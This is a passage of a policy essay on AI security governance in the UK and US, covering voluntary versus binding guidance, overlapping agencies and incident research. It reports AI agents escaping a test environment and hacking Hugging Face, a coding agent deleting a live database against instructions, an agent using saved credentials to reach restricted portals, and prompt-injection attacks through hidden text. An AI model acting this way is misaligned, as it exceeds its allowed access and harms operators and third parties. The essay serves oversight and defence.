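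The government has kept adding to the bill. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) described proposals in August that included a possible ban on buying from risky vendors. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services against AI risks. These include loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. Loss of control can happen without an attacker, so addressing it goes beyond AI system security. The government would also look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses.

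Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, promised in a speech to "legislate wherever necessary". He thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that the UK would suffer a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

An amendment followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Secondary legislation would set out the details after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted the clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a power intended for learning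 from incidents can be broadly worded. How far it reaches in practice will depend on the secondary legislation and on whether foreign companies cooperate.

A House of Lords committee, by contrast, concluded that the bill falls short of the security standards the country needs, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The committee wanted wider regulation, and regulators with enough resources to enforce it. Those resources matter just as much as the wider regulation, because the fine has to be larger when the chance of getting caught is smaller. In the broker's example, a one-in-ten chance required a fine of £120,000, and a one-in-twenty chance would require £240,000.

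The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November 2026. Four days later, Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) still described it as going through Parliament.

### The case for keeping advice voluntary

People who defend voluntary guidance can accept the calculations about externalities and still doubt that binding rules would help, partly because officials can correct advice quickly. When the 2024 joint guidance was too reassuring about filtering out prompt injection, David C could respond with a blog post. If the law had required those filters, companies would have had to keep paying for them until someone amended the law, and auditors might have approved chatbots that were still easy to hijack.

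Britain's rules for telecoms companies show how slowly a statutory code can change. The government issued the code in 2022 and planned to review it periodically. According to techUK's *Telecoms security and resilience* (2026), the first update did not come until June 2026, and the new version then had to be laid before Parliament for 40 days. The UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022* (2026) acknowledges that parts of the code needed updating for new threats and technologies. An AI security code from 2022 would have been written before most companies had used a chatbot or an agent that can approve refunds.

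However, Parliament's 40 days account for very little of that delay. Most of it came before the final text existed, and voluntary documents can take just as long if the government consults widely on them. The voluntary AI Code went at least 15 months without an update, even though the government had promised to align it with the ETSI text. Blog posts are quick to produce because one expert can write them, and the NCSC could keep publishing them even with a law in place.

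Lawmakers can also put a general duty in the law and leave the technical details to standards, as the EU does. The duty then goes out of date more slowly, but companies don't know exactly what to do until the standards are published.

Another argument against binding requirements is that companies talk more freely to an adviser than to a regulator. If the broker discovered that hidden text in a claim letter had caused its chatbot to email out 300 customer records, it might call a cyber centre that evening and describe everything it did wrong. If the centre could fine it, it would probably call a lawyer first. But this is a stronger argument for keeping the adviser and the regulator apart, as the UK already does for essential services, than for having no regulator.

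Voluntary openness also has limits. Chris Painter, the president of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Congress in September that METR had investigated a serious incident at OpenAI by invitation. Johnson (2026) writes in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* that nondisclosure agreements let such investigators publish some findings but restrict what they can say about the rest. A company that invites investigators on these terms is more open than one that refuses, but it still has some control over what others learn.

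### The dispute in Washington

In that incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is a clear example of an externality, because one company's security failure harmed another. It also increased pressure for regulation in the United States, which President Trump has resisted. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) describes how Trump and his officials argued for fewer rules by warning that China could come to dominate AI.

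Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued at a public event on 1 October that once government gets directly involved, it tends to want to "adjust the dials directly", and that this is difficult to reverse (Starks, 2026, *National cyber director*). He thought direct involvement would slow innovation while the United States benefits from its lead. He preferred to work with industry, including on tests and on the isolated environments that are supposed to contain AI agents. He added that engineering work on awareness of such problems had increased "by an order of magnitude" since the Hugging Face incident.

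His worry that rules are hard to reverse is reasonable, because a rule creates compliance staff, consultants and auditors with an interest in keeping it, and officials who repeal it risk being blamed for the next breach. But according to Starks, he gave no example of a security rule that had slowed AI development. The increase in engineering work is also awkward evidence for his side, since it came after another company had been hacked.

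Cairncross's approach is more convincing for model theft. He warned that Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, a form of model extraction. A developer loses much of its advantage if a competitor copies its model this way, so it already has a strong reason to prevent copying. It has less reason to act when the likely victims are customers, or unrelated companies like Hugging Face.

Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, took the other side in a framework published on 7 October. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, summarises it as mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers. Six days later, she and the Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to the White House to request a national response based on "standards, testing, auditing, and defensive AI" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell,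 Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

The senators want CAISSI, the government's testing centre, to lead work on measurable standards and to have enough money and expertise to do it. The standards would apply to the places where companies develop, train and test their models, and would include protection against agents that escape. National laboratories would also test models, and universities and private evaluators would have a larger role than they do now, when AI companies choose most of their own testers.

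These requests would provide much of what a binding law needs, though they would not bind a company by themselves. A regulator can't enforce a standard that nobody can measure, or rely on tests whose terms the company sets. The requests are also compatible with a voluntary system, which may be why a Republican could sign the letter.

Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that some senators were considering a looser obligation, known as a duty of care, which would let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm. This duty would need less updating than a list of controls, because what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. But it is less predictable, since a company may not find out whether its precautions were reasonable until something goes wrong. An official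 or judge deciding this would probably look at published guidance and standards, and a developer that had ignored them would have to explain why.

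## Whether new bodies duplicate or fill gaps

Testing institutes, clearinghouses and AI regulators add to the number of public bodies a company may have to deal with. Supporters of the existing cyber centres think this wastes money and confuses people. Supporters of the new bodies reply that these bodies do work nobody was doing before. Each side can be right about some bodies, because bodies can overlap by advising the same company, collecting the same reports or claiming the same decision.

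### Advice, reports and decisions

The broker's IT manager might find two official guides to securing chatbots. If they give the same advice, the second has cost some public money and taken an hour of the manager's time. If one recommends filtering claim letters for hidden instructions and the other warns that filters do little, the manager may well follow the cheaper advice or ignore both. A second adviser is useful when it knows something the first doesn't, such as how insurance fraudsters work, or when it reaches companies the first doesn't. Agencies can avoid contradicting one another by signing a single document, as 23 of them did with the 2023 guidelines.

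When two bodies collect the same kinds of reports, they may together learn more than either would alone. Suppose there are 100 attacks on company chatbots in a year, and each body hears about 60 of them at random. On average, both would hear about the same 36 attacks, so together they would know about 84. But unless they compared their records, each would know about only 60, and anyone who added their totals would count 120.

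In May 2000, an information-sharing organisation for American financial companies learned of the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did, but did not alert the relevant agencies directly. The government lost hours in which it could have tried to stop the virus, though an earlier warning might not have been enough. The virus eventually spread to an estimated 10% of internet-connected devices, according to CNAS's *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026).

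Overlapping decisions may do the most harm. A developer might satisfy one agency and then be stopped by another, or each agency might assume the other was dealing with a problem. A second opinion can still be useful, which is why many firms require two signatures on a payment. Mingyan (Iris) Liu's proposal for independent assessors would give the NSA that kind of check. Problems are more likely when two agencies can each act alone and nobody has decided what happens if they disagree.

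Something similar happened in the United States in June 2026. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that three agencies shared responsibility for setting up classified tests of AI models, but Executive Order 14409 avoided a conflict over the results by giving the NSA's director the final say. The order did not prevent a conflict with the Commerce Department, which restricted two of Anthropic's models ten days later, and cooperating with the NSA offered no protection against this. The two agencies used different legal powers, but for Anthropic both raised the same practical issue of who could use its models and when.

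### Gold Eagle and the older vulnerability programmes

The US government already had several programmes for software flaws when it launched Gold Eagle. The best known are the National Vulnerability Database, CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, and the CVE list, which gives each publicly known flaw a unique number. SC Media noted at the launch that the government had not explained how Gold Eagle would work with CISA's existing programmes.

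| Programme | Run by | When it handles a flaw | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon | Before the flaw is public | Validation, merging of duplicate reports, priority for repair |
| CVE list | MITRE, a non-profit, with funding from CISA | Usually when the flaw becomes public | A unique number and a short description |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST | After the flaw has a CVE number | Details such as severity and the products affected |
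| Catalogue of exploited flaws | CISA | Once attackers are known to have used the flaw | Deadlines for federal agencies |

A flaw in the library that opens the broker's claim letters could pass through all four programmes. Gold Eagle would confirm it and help the maintainers prepare a fix. On publication it would have a CVE number, so that the maintainers, the broker and the broker's scanning software all used the same identifier for it. NIST could then add a severity score, and CISA would list the flaw if attackers began using it. These are mostly different jobs done in sequence, so the number of programmes is not in itself evidence of duplication.

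They overlap more in ranking flaws. The broker might see a high severity score in NIST's database, no entry in CISA's catalogue and a low priority from Gold Eagle. All three could be correct, because the score measures how much damage the flaw could do, the catalogue records whether attackers are known to have used it, and Gold Eagle's priority is partly a prediction. But an IT manager who doesn't know this will see three conflicting opinions, and may reasonably want one of the agencies to say whether to install the update today.

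Gold Eagle also overlaps with CISA's older process for receiving reports. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, CISA wants people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", while Gold Eagle handles reports of flaws found with AI. This division is odd because two researchers can find the same flaw, one with a model and one by hand. The harm should be small, since both kinds of report end up in VINCE, where staff can match them. According to the same alert, companies should keep reporting active attacks through existing incident channels. A broker attacked through a new flaw might therefore have to file two reports, but they would contain different information and serve different purposes.

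The government created Gold Eagle partly to reduce duplication. One of the aims the White House gave at the launch was to coordinate who scans which software. Duplicate work is a real problem, as the 1,654 duplicates in Anthropic's ledger show. Gold Eagle can reduce it only if other searchers take part, and the number of searchers is growing. In August 2026, California announced its own programme for finding vulnerabilities, and the Linux Foundation is working with companies to search open-source software. Neither has to tell Gold Eagle what it is scanning.

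Some backup for these programmes would be useful, because in April 2025 MITRE's contract to run the CVE list came within a day of expiring before CISA extended it. Gold Eagle would have been a poor substitute, because it mainly handles flaws before they are public, and defenders still need a common public list afterwards. It also relies on some of the same people. CISA funds the CVE list, sponsors VINCE, maintains the catalogue of exploited flaws and helps to run Gold Eagle, so a staff shortage at CISA could weaken all of them at once.

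### The White House task force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, lists other members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) adds the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI. Neither list includes anyone from CISA.

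CISA's absence from the White House AI task force is surprising because Trump wants the group to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure operators, and CISA describes itself as the national coordinator for protecting that infrastructure. Geller noticed the absence the day after the announcement (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). Four weeks later, CISA was still missing from public discussions of the group. Experts told Geller that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators as a result (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

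Their prediction is plausible. A water company with a question about AI needs to talk to someone who knows how water companies work, and cabinet members are unlikely to have the time or the expertise. If the task force asks for information that CISA already has, operators will have to provide it twice. If it advises them without consulting CISA, its advice may conflict with the agency's. Public accounts don't mention CISA taking part in the work, but its staff may be contributing privately, and the task force, which had existed for only a month, could still bring the agency in.

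The task force's meeting on 12 November gave more reason to worry about duplicate reporting. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members discussed how to get critical industries to report attacks that use AI, and that Emil Michael, the vice chair, described progress on national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. CISA was already working on its own rules for reporting cyber incidents, which as of June 2025 were due by November, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025).

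Victims would find it hard to use a separate channel for AI-enabled attacks. If criminals broke into the broker's old email server, the IT manager might never learn whether they had used an AI model. The task force could avoid this problem by asking about AI on an existing incident form, and it may yet do so. Reports from AI developers are different, because a developer may be the only one who knows that its agent has escaped from a test. In 2026, developers disclosed several such escapes weeks or months after they happened, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. A standard for developers could therefore fill a gap, especially if somebody enforced it.

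The group also discussed legal protection for infrastructure companies that report flaws and attacks. This is the best argument for involving the White House, since CISA cannot grant that protection alone. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already provides some, but it has lapsed twice since September 2025, once for more than six weeks, and is due to expire again in December 2026. A legislative staffer quoted by CNAS estimated that losing the law would reduce the flow of threat information by "maybe an 80 to 90 percent". That is one person's guess, and one of the CNAS article's writers runs an organisation for sharing threat information. Even so, a company's lawyers will probably worry more about an expired law than about which agency receives the report.

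CNAS also found that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance on the law, which the department updated in November 2025, does not mention AI. Companies therefore can't be sure that the law protects them when they report, for example, queries that suggest someone is trying to copy a model. Congress could fill this gap without creating a new body.

The task force has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and what the federal government should be responsible for. The report could settle who does what. Until then, the White House has both a new coordinator and a national cyber director, whose office led the early calls with technology companies about Mythos.

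### What CISA has lost

A new body may be necessary even if its role overlaps with an existing one, if the existing body can no longer do the work. CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025. More than a thousand people left, including important specialists in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In a November 2025 memo, Madhu Gottumukkala, then the agency's acting director, wrote that the reductions had limited its ability to support national security. Cybersecurity Dive, which obtained the memo, reported that about 40% of posts in key areas were vacant. The memo is stronger evidence than complaints from the administration's opponents because the agency's own leader admitted the problem to his staff.

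The losses affected AI in particular. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025, and at first had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model, although other agencies did. One person in the industry told Axios that the cuts had made it harder to know whom to send threat intelligence to. Supporters of existing centres base much of their case on the centres' industry contacts, so this difficulty weakens that case in the United States, at least for now.

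CISA also lost some of its arrangements for meeting companies. In March 2025 Kristi Noem, then the Homeland Security secretary, ended a partnership council that dated from 2006, and many of CISA's meetings with industry stopped. The department introduced a new arrangement, ANCHOR-CI, in July 2026. Bob Kolasky, a former CISA official, told CyberScoop that it was still an open question whether this would be an improvement. It might be, given that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, has said that the old council's charter never explicitly covered cybersecurity and that some infrastructure operators had no clear place in it.

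State and local governments also lost federal funding for the Multi-State ISAC, which then moved to paid membership. Lohrmann (2025), in *Revisiting CISA Priorities for FY2026 and Beyond*, wrote that many, if not most, state and local technology leaders would mention this first if asked about CISA's activities. A large state can presumably afford the fee more easily than a small town. The Center for Internet Security's pilot with OpenAI may help some of these governments find software flaws, but a town cannot learn from those flaws who is attacking its neighbours.

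None of the newer bodies clearly replaces what was lost. Gold Eagle needs CISA's help to check reports of flaws. The task force's senior officials can change policy but won't handle calls from water companies. Most of the lost work was routine, such as maintaining contacts and visiting infrastructure operators, and adding more senior coordinators will not restore it.

CISA is now trying to rebuild. About 250 people had tentative job offers in September 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. They would replace at most a quarter of those who left. The agency's new strategy includes a year-long review of its capabilities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*. But the administration's budget proposal for the next year would cut up to $707 million and as many as 766 full-time posts, Axios reported in May, so the agency could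 shrink even as it hires.

The job losses at CISA did not necessarily all make the country less secure. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected critical infrastructure even before the cuts. CISA said it had ended certain red-team contracts to eliminate duplication. PYMNTS's *CISA Shifts Focus to Risk Management Amid AI Surge and Hiring Push* contrasts this statement with former officials' accounts of cuts affecting more than 100 people. Two teams that test the same system may be redundant or may find different weaknesses, so CISA's explanation does not establish whether the cut was sensible. In August, DiMolfetta's *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts* (2026) reported that House Democrats had asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to assess what CISA lost. An audit comparing services before and after the cuts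 would be much more informative than the number of departures.

### The British merger of 2016

Britain had a similar problem ten years earlier and chose to merge organisations. In September 2016, shortly before the NCSC opened, the National Audit Office reported that at least 12 teams or organisations at the centre of government had a role in protecting information. It also found that departments were confused about where to go for advice, which makes this a documented case of harmful overlap. The auditors expected the NCSC to bring much of the expertise together, but thought the government would also need wider reforms.

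Parliament's later criticisms were mostly about speed and resources. In February 2017 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had taken too long to consolidate an "alphabet soup" of agencies. It wanted a plan that explained whom the NCSC would help and how. In November 2018 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy was concerned that people expected more of the NCSC than its resources allowed. Merging agencies can make it clearer whom a company should call, but it doesn't by itself add staff.

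These reports support the claim that one well-known adviser is easier to find than twelve. They don't establish that companies received better advice after the merger, let alone that they suffered fewer attacks. The NCSC also inherited working teams from the organisations it replaced, an advantage that a new American body would lack today.

### How the NCSC and the AI Security Institute divide the work

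The UK partly moved away from the single-centre model in 2023 when it created what is now the AI Security Institute. This has changed little for most companies, because the NCSC still advises them. Neither body is a regulator, so they have no competing powers.

The work of the NCSC and the institute overlaps most in their dealings with AI developers and their research on AI-enabled attacks. A developer in London might discuss how to protect its model's weights with the NCSC, then give the institute access to the same model for testing. These tasks need different skills, although the developer may have to explain its systems twice. Both bodies also study how AI helps attackers, but the institute tests what models can do, whereas the NCSC sees what attackers do to real organisations. Each kind of evidence helps to correct the other. For example, tests may show that a model is capable of an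 attack that criminals have not yet tried.

At the government's hackathons, specialists from both bodies worked alongside departments on the same code. This is a good sign, but the division of work also depends on what happens after a test. Suppose the institute discovered that a particular phrase made a popular open-weight model ignore its instructions. The developer could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't change the copy on the broker's server. The NCSC would have to warn companies like the broker, and it could do so only if the institute passed on the details. If the handover were poor, those companies could go unwarned, even though the two bodies had seemed to cover everything.

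A company in the UK can now read the NCSC's 2023 guidelines, DSIT's code of practice and the ETSI standard, which cover much the same ground. They rarely conflict, because the code is based on the guidelines and the standard is based on the code. The main drawback is the time a small firm needs to work out which one to use, and the NCSC could shorten this by recommending one on its website.

### Documented overlaps and feared ones

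The best-documented harmful overlap is still the British one that the auditors described in 2016. In the United States, there is good evidence of duplicated searching because Anthropic counted the duplicates. The Commerce Department's action in June also showed that two agencies could separately restrict a developer's models. Gold Eagle overlaps modestly with the older vulnerability programmes, but nobody has measured how much time this wastes. Duplicate reporting to the White House task force is only a fear so far, since the group was still discussing its plans in November.

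CISA's lost capacity is better documented than most of these overlaps. Critics of new bodies often assume that an existing centre already does the work, which in 2026 was a safer assumption in Britain than in the United States. But the loss is not a general reason to create new bodies, because rehiring specialists at CISA might fill the same gap with less disruption. A more useful test is whether a proposed body brings people, access or legal powers that the existing centre lacks and could not easily get. The AI Security Institute passes because of its testers and its access to unreleased models. The White House task force could pass if it obtained lasting legal protection for companies that report attacks, but not if it only met companies that CISA already knows.

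## Whether the advice addresses how AI systems are actually attacked

Official advice helps only if it addresses the ways AI systems actually come to harm. Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI security incidents have causes that official guidance covers. Some researchers have come close by sorting incidents by cause, and others have compared guidance documents with a list of known problems.

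### What causes the incidents people report

The most careful classification so far covers AI agents. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 253 reports, from January 2025 to October 2026, of agents that had caused harm or served an attacker's purposes. They used AI models to find the reports, compare each with the most detailed source available and label its cause. Two models from different companies each labelled every incident, and a third settled disagreements. One of the researchers checked 30 incidents and agreed with all the labels. The comparison with sources showed that 76 records needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name, and that two contradicted their sources altogether. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and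 attributed the deletion to human error.

Untrusted instructions, a category that covers prompt injection, were the root cause of 41% of the 199 incidents that met the study's criteria. That share doesn't measure how much damage prompt injection does, because the sample includes researchers' demonstrations on commercial products and developers' own tests as well as cases in which somebody suffered real harm. Of the 72 cases of real harm, only two were prompt injection, and 62 involved no attacker.

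In those 62 cases, an agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although the customer had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the published account, this happened because the agent's development work used the same database as the live site.

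Wang and colleagues tested that explanation by building two offline copies of the situation, one in which the agent's tests used the live database and one in which they used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. The researchers did the same for 95 other incidents. Across all of them, five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, but in at most 1% once the researchers had removed the hazard.

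The cyber centres' advice covers this kind of hazard well. An agent that has no password for the live database can't delete it, and the agencies were already telling organisations to restrict agents' access before most of these incidents. The same advice applies to a case the Australian government began investigating in September 2026, after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. When the researchers recreated the case, models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions. Credentials that expire when a job is done would have made this much harder.

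These figures probably understate the number of attacks. A firm notices immediately when an agent wipes its database, and the owner may well complain online, but a firm may never discover that hidden text in a letter made its chatbot email out customers' records. If it does find out, it has good reasons to keep quiet. The study also leaves out attacks in which no agent takes an action, such as the theft of a model. The low count of harmful prompt injections is therefore weak evidence that the broker can ignore prompt injection. The 62 cases do give the broker good reason to plan for accidents as well.

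A broader classification is less informative about attacks. Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, sorted 133 incidents from late May to mid-November 2025, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. He classed 81 of them (61%) as misuse, 36 (27%) as unreliable outputs and seven (5%) as supply chain problems. Guidance on securing a chatbot would not address deepfakes, but his misuse category combines them with prompt injection and disinformation, so readers can't tell how many of the 81 were attacks on an AI system.

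Part of the difficulty is that the database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes this in comparing 320 of the database's incidents with AI companies' policies on reporting flaws. Huwyler's paper is also inconsistent. His methods section names unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, but his results put misuse first and include few cases of bias. The 5% figure for supply chains is some reason not to assume that poisoned models like the broker's are common, though seven cases are too few to conclude much.

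### What the frameworks leave out

In *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026) listed ten causes of failure in government bodies that use AI. They then rated whether five widely used frameworks, including NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and its separate framework for AI risks, covered each cause fully, partially or not at all.

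They concluded that no framework covered three of the causes in enough practical detail. The first was "shadow AI", meaning staff use of AI tools without their employer's approval. The second was that staff can adopt a new tool in minutes, while an organisation takes months to write rules for it. The third was that often no department is responsible for such use.

Shadow AI is a gap, and probably a large one. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with an AI platform. At the broker, an employee might paste a customer's medical claim into a free public chatbot for a summary. Nothing the broker did to protect its own chatbot would prevent this. The 2024 joint guidance from the NSA and its partners would not have helped either, because it excluded organisations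 that only use other people's AI systems.

The rest of the comparison is less persuasive. No control in a framework could make organisations write rules as fast as staff download tools. The researchers chose the ten causes themselves from earlier literature and have not yet tested the list with interviews or case studies. They also credit NIST's AI framework with an "Explain function" that is not among the four functions they list for it. And they rated general frameworks rather than the cyber centres' own guides to AI, so their findings do not show whether those guides have the same gaps.

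### How quickly the October 2026 guidance arrived

Even good advice can arrive too late. In the summer of 2026, several leading AI companies disclosed that models under test had reached outside systems. The NSA, CISA and CAISSI, the testing centre at NIST, responded on 16 October with ten voluntary practices.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. It also covers near misses that could foreseeably have become incidents. The practices follow the five stages of handling an incident.

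- To prepare, developers should build technical safeguards and get their staff ready to respond.
- To detect incidents, they should monitor for unexpected activity and make sure that the monitoring itself is sound and secure.
- To respond, they should collect and keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- To recover, they should check and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work.
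- To report, they should coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

The technical safeguards are the most detailed part. The agencies advise developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, use computers that they discard after one test, and limit network access to an approved list where possible. Developers should also restrict agents to intended communication channels and watch for ways a model's weights could be copied. The agencies tell them to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Both people and AI systems should try to break the safeguards before use, but AI systems should do so only where a mistake could not harm critical systems.

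CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes the main organisational recommendations. The agencies want outside monitoring tools to check that models do not use tools or privileges they should not have, and independent auditors to assess the developers' controls. They also want each company to have a policy for when to take a model or a test offline. Senior executives, they say, should be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, and should hear about the risks before deciding.

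This guidance was slow to follow the first serious warnings. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) urged planning for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. The research organisation RAND published their report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, on 30 July 2025, more than 14 months before the guidance. NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents, with over 400 participants, on 14 May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the resulting report came out at the beginning of November, about two weeks after the guidance it might have informed.

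The agencies look better if their response is timed from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Three agencies then produced a detailed joint document in about three months, which is fast for governments. CISA (2026) and its partners had also given a more general warning in their guidance on adopting agents, released on 1 May.

Publishing guidance sooner might not have changed much, however, because much of the advice these companies needed had been available for years and they had not applied it thoroughly to their own tests. According to CyberScoop, security experts said the companies' test environments that summer had lacked proper technical controls and outside monitoring. Restricting access and monitoring systems are among the oldest recommendations in cybersecurity, and the 2023 joint guidelines had already recommended that AI developers limit what their systems could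 do.

The newer parts of the document address questions that ordinary guides leave unanswered, such as when it is safe to let an agent resume work. Some of these parts are unfinished. For example, the agencies want developers to score the severity of incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work.

At least one recommendation also looks weak on its own. The agencies tell developers to give agents instructions that clearly state a task's scope and limits. Replit's agent was clearly told to change nothing without permission, and it deleted the database anyway. In Wang and colleagues' tests, restating a rule left most of the harm in place. A warning that named the specific hazard and its consequence worked much better, reducing harm to 2% for one model, but whoever writes the warning must already know about the hazard. Developers should therefore rely more on limits enforced by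 software, which the guidance also recommends.

Wang and colleagues estimate that rerunning their recreated incidents on a new model costs a company between $0.54 and $47. A cyber centre could afford to test its advice this way for every major release and revise it when models start to make different mistakes.

### What the NCSC meant by preventable attacks

In November 2026 the UK's cyber centre, the NCSC, appeared to say that its advice matches real attacks very well. Its blog post *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes a rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the post's conclusion that good cybersecurity practice can prevent "nearly everything the NCSC has seen". None of the weaknesses being exploited was new.

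The post describes AI-enabled attacks, in which criminals take software that security testers built to check their clients' defences, connect it to a cheap AI model and point it at a target. The agent searches for weaknesses such as a forgotten password key or an unprotected connection between two programs. It works faster and more thoroughly than a person and costs little to run. The broker's old email server is the sort of target such an agent would find.

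Hidden text in a claim letter attacks the AI system itself, so the chatbot might still follow the hidden instructions even if the broker followed all the ordinary good practice the NCSC had in mind. A manager who read a headline about preventable "AI attacks" could easily conclude that the chatbot was safe too. The NCSC's longer forecast, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, also looks at AI-enabled threats, up to 2028.

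Even for AI-enabled attacks, the finding needs some caution. The NCSC is assessing its own advice, and it claims only that good practice could have prevented these attacks, not that organisations with good practice escaped them. It also notes that current attack software is noisy and therefore easy to detect, so the cases it has seen are less likely to include quieter attacks. Still, the finding is probably right for the attacks it describes, because the centre handles real incidents and has no obvious reason to play down a threat it has spent the year warning about.

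Good practice may soon prevent a smaller share of attacks. On 1 December, a week after the blog post, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told all organisations that progress in advanced models had changed the risks they face. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* explains that two models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw. Good practice such as prompt updating works best against known weaknesses, and attackers' agents could begin to find new ones regularly.

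### Why prompt injection has no complete remedy

Advisers can recommend only fixes that exist. Safer file formats deal with malicious code in a downloaded model, but there is no comparable fix for prompt injection. In the NCSC's clearest statement on this, a post from December 2025, David C told firms that they could make the attack rarer but should expect some attempts to succeed.

Making successful attacks rarer is not enough if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose the broker installs a filter, and only one malicious letter in 100 gets past it and misleads the chatbot. If an attacker sends 100 different letters, each with an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 500 letters, it is over 99%, and sending letters costs the attacker almost nothing. A parameterised query, by contrast, blocks SQL injection equally reliably however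 many times the attacker tries.

The real odds could be worse for the broker, because attackers learn. In the American government's hijacking tests, the strongest attack written for a particular model worked far more often than the strongest standard one. An attacker who finds a wording that works will also reuse it. The broker's limit of £200 per refund would not help much then, since 50 letters with the same wording could cost £10,000. A daily limit of £400 on the chatbot's total refunds would cap the loss however many letters got through.

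This is why the more recent advice concentrates on what a misled chatbot can do. The experiments by Wang and colleagues support that approach. Checks that looked for particular wording in an agent's actions failed to stop some rephrased attacks. When a user had to confirm actions, or when software tracked where data came from and where it was going, the five models caused no harm. The tests used small simulated environments, and a determined attacker might do better. If an employee at the broker must confirm every refund, the chatbot also saves less work, and the employee may stop reading requests carefully after a few hundred genuine ones.

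The October guidance on AI agents leaves prompt injection to other documents. NIST, NSA and CISA classify an action caused by a malicious prompt or a planted backdoor as "instructed", so neither can be the primary cause of a control incident. The distinction makes sense in theory, because an agent that exceeds its limits without being instructed to has a different fault from one that follows an attacker's instructions. But a developer whose agent has just entered another company's network may not know for days which has happened, and will need advice on both from the start.

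In October 2026 the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book, which sets out difficult problems for researchers. Prompt injection has no solution yet, so the most honest advice is for a firm to give a chatbot only those powers whose misuse it could tolerate.

### What to do first

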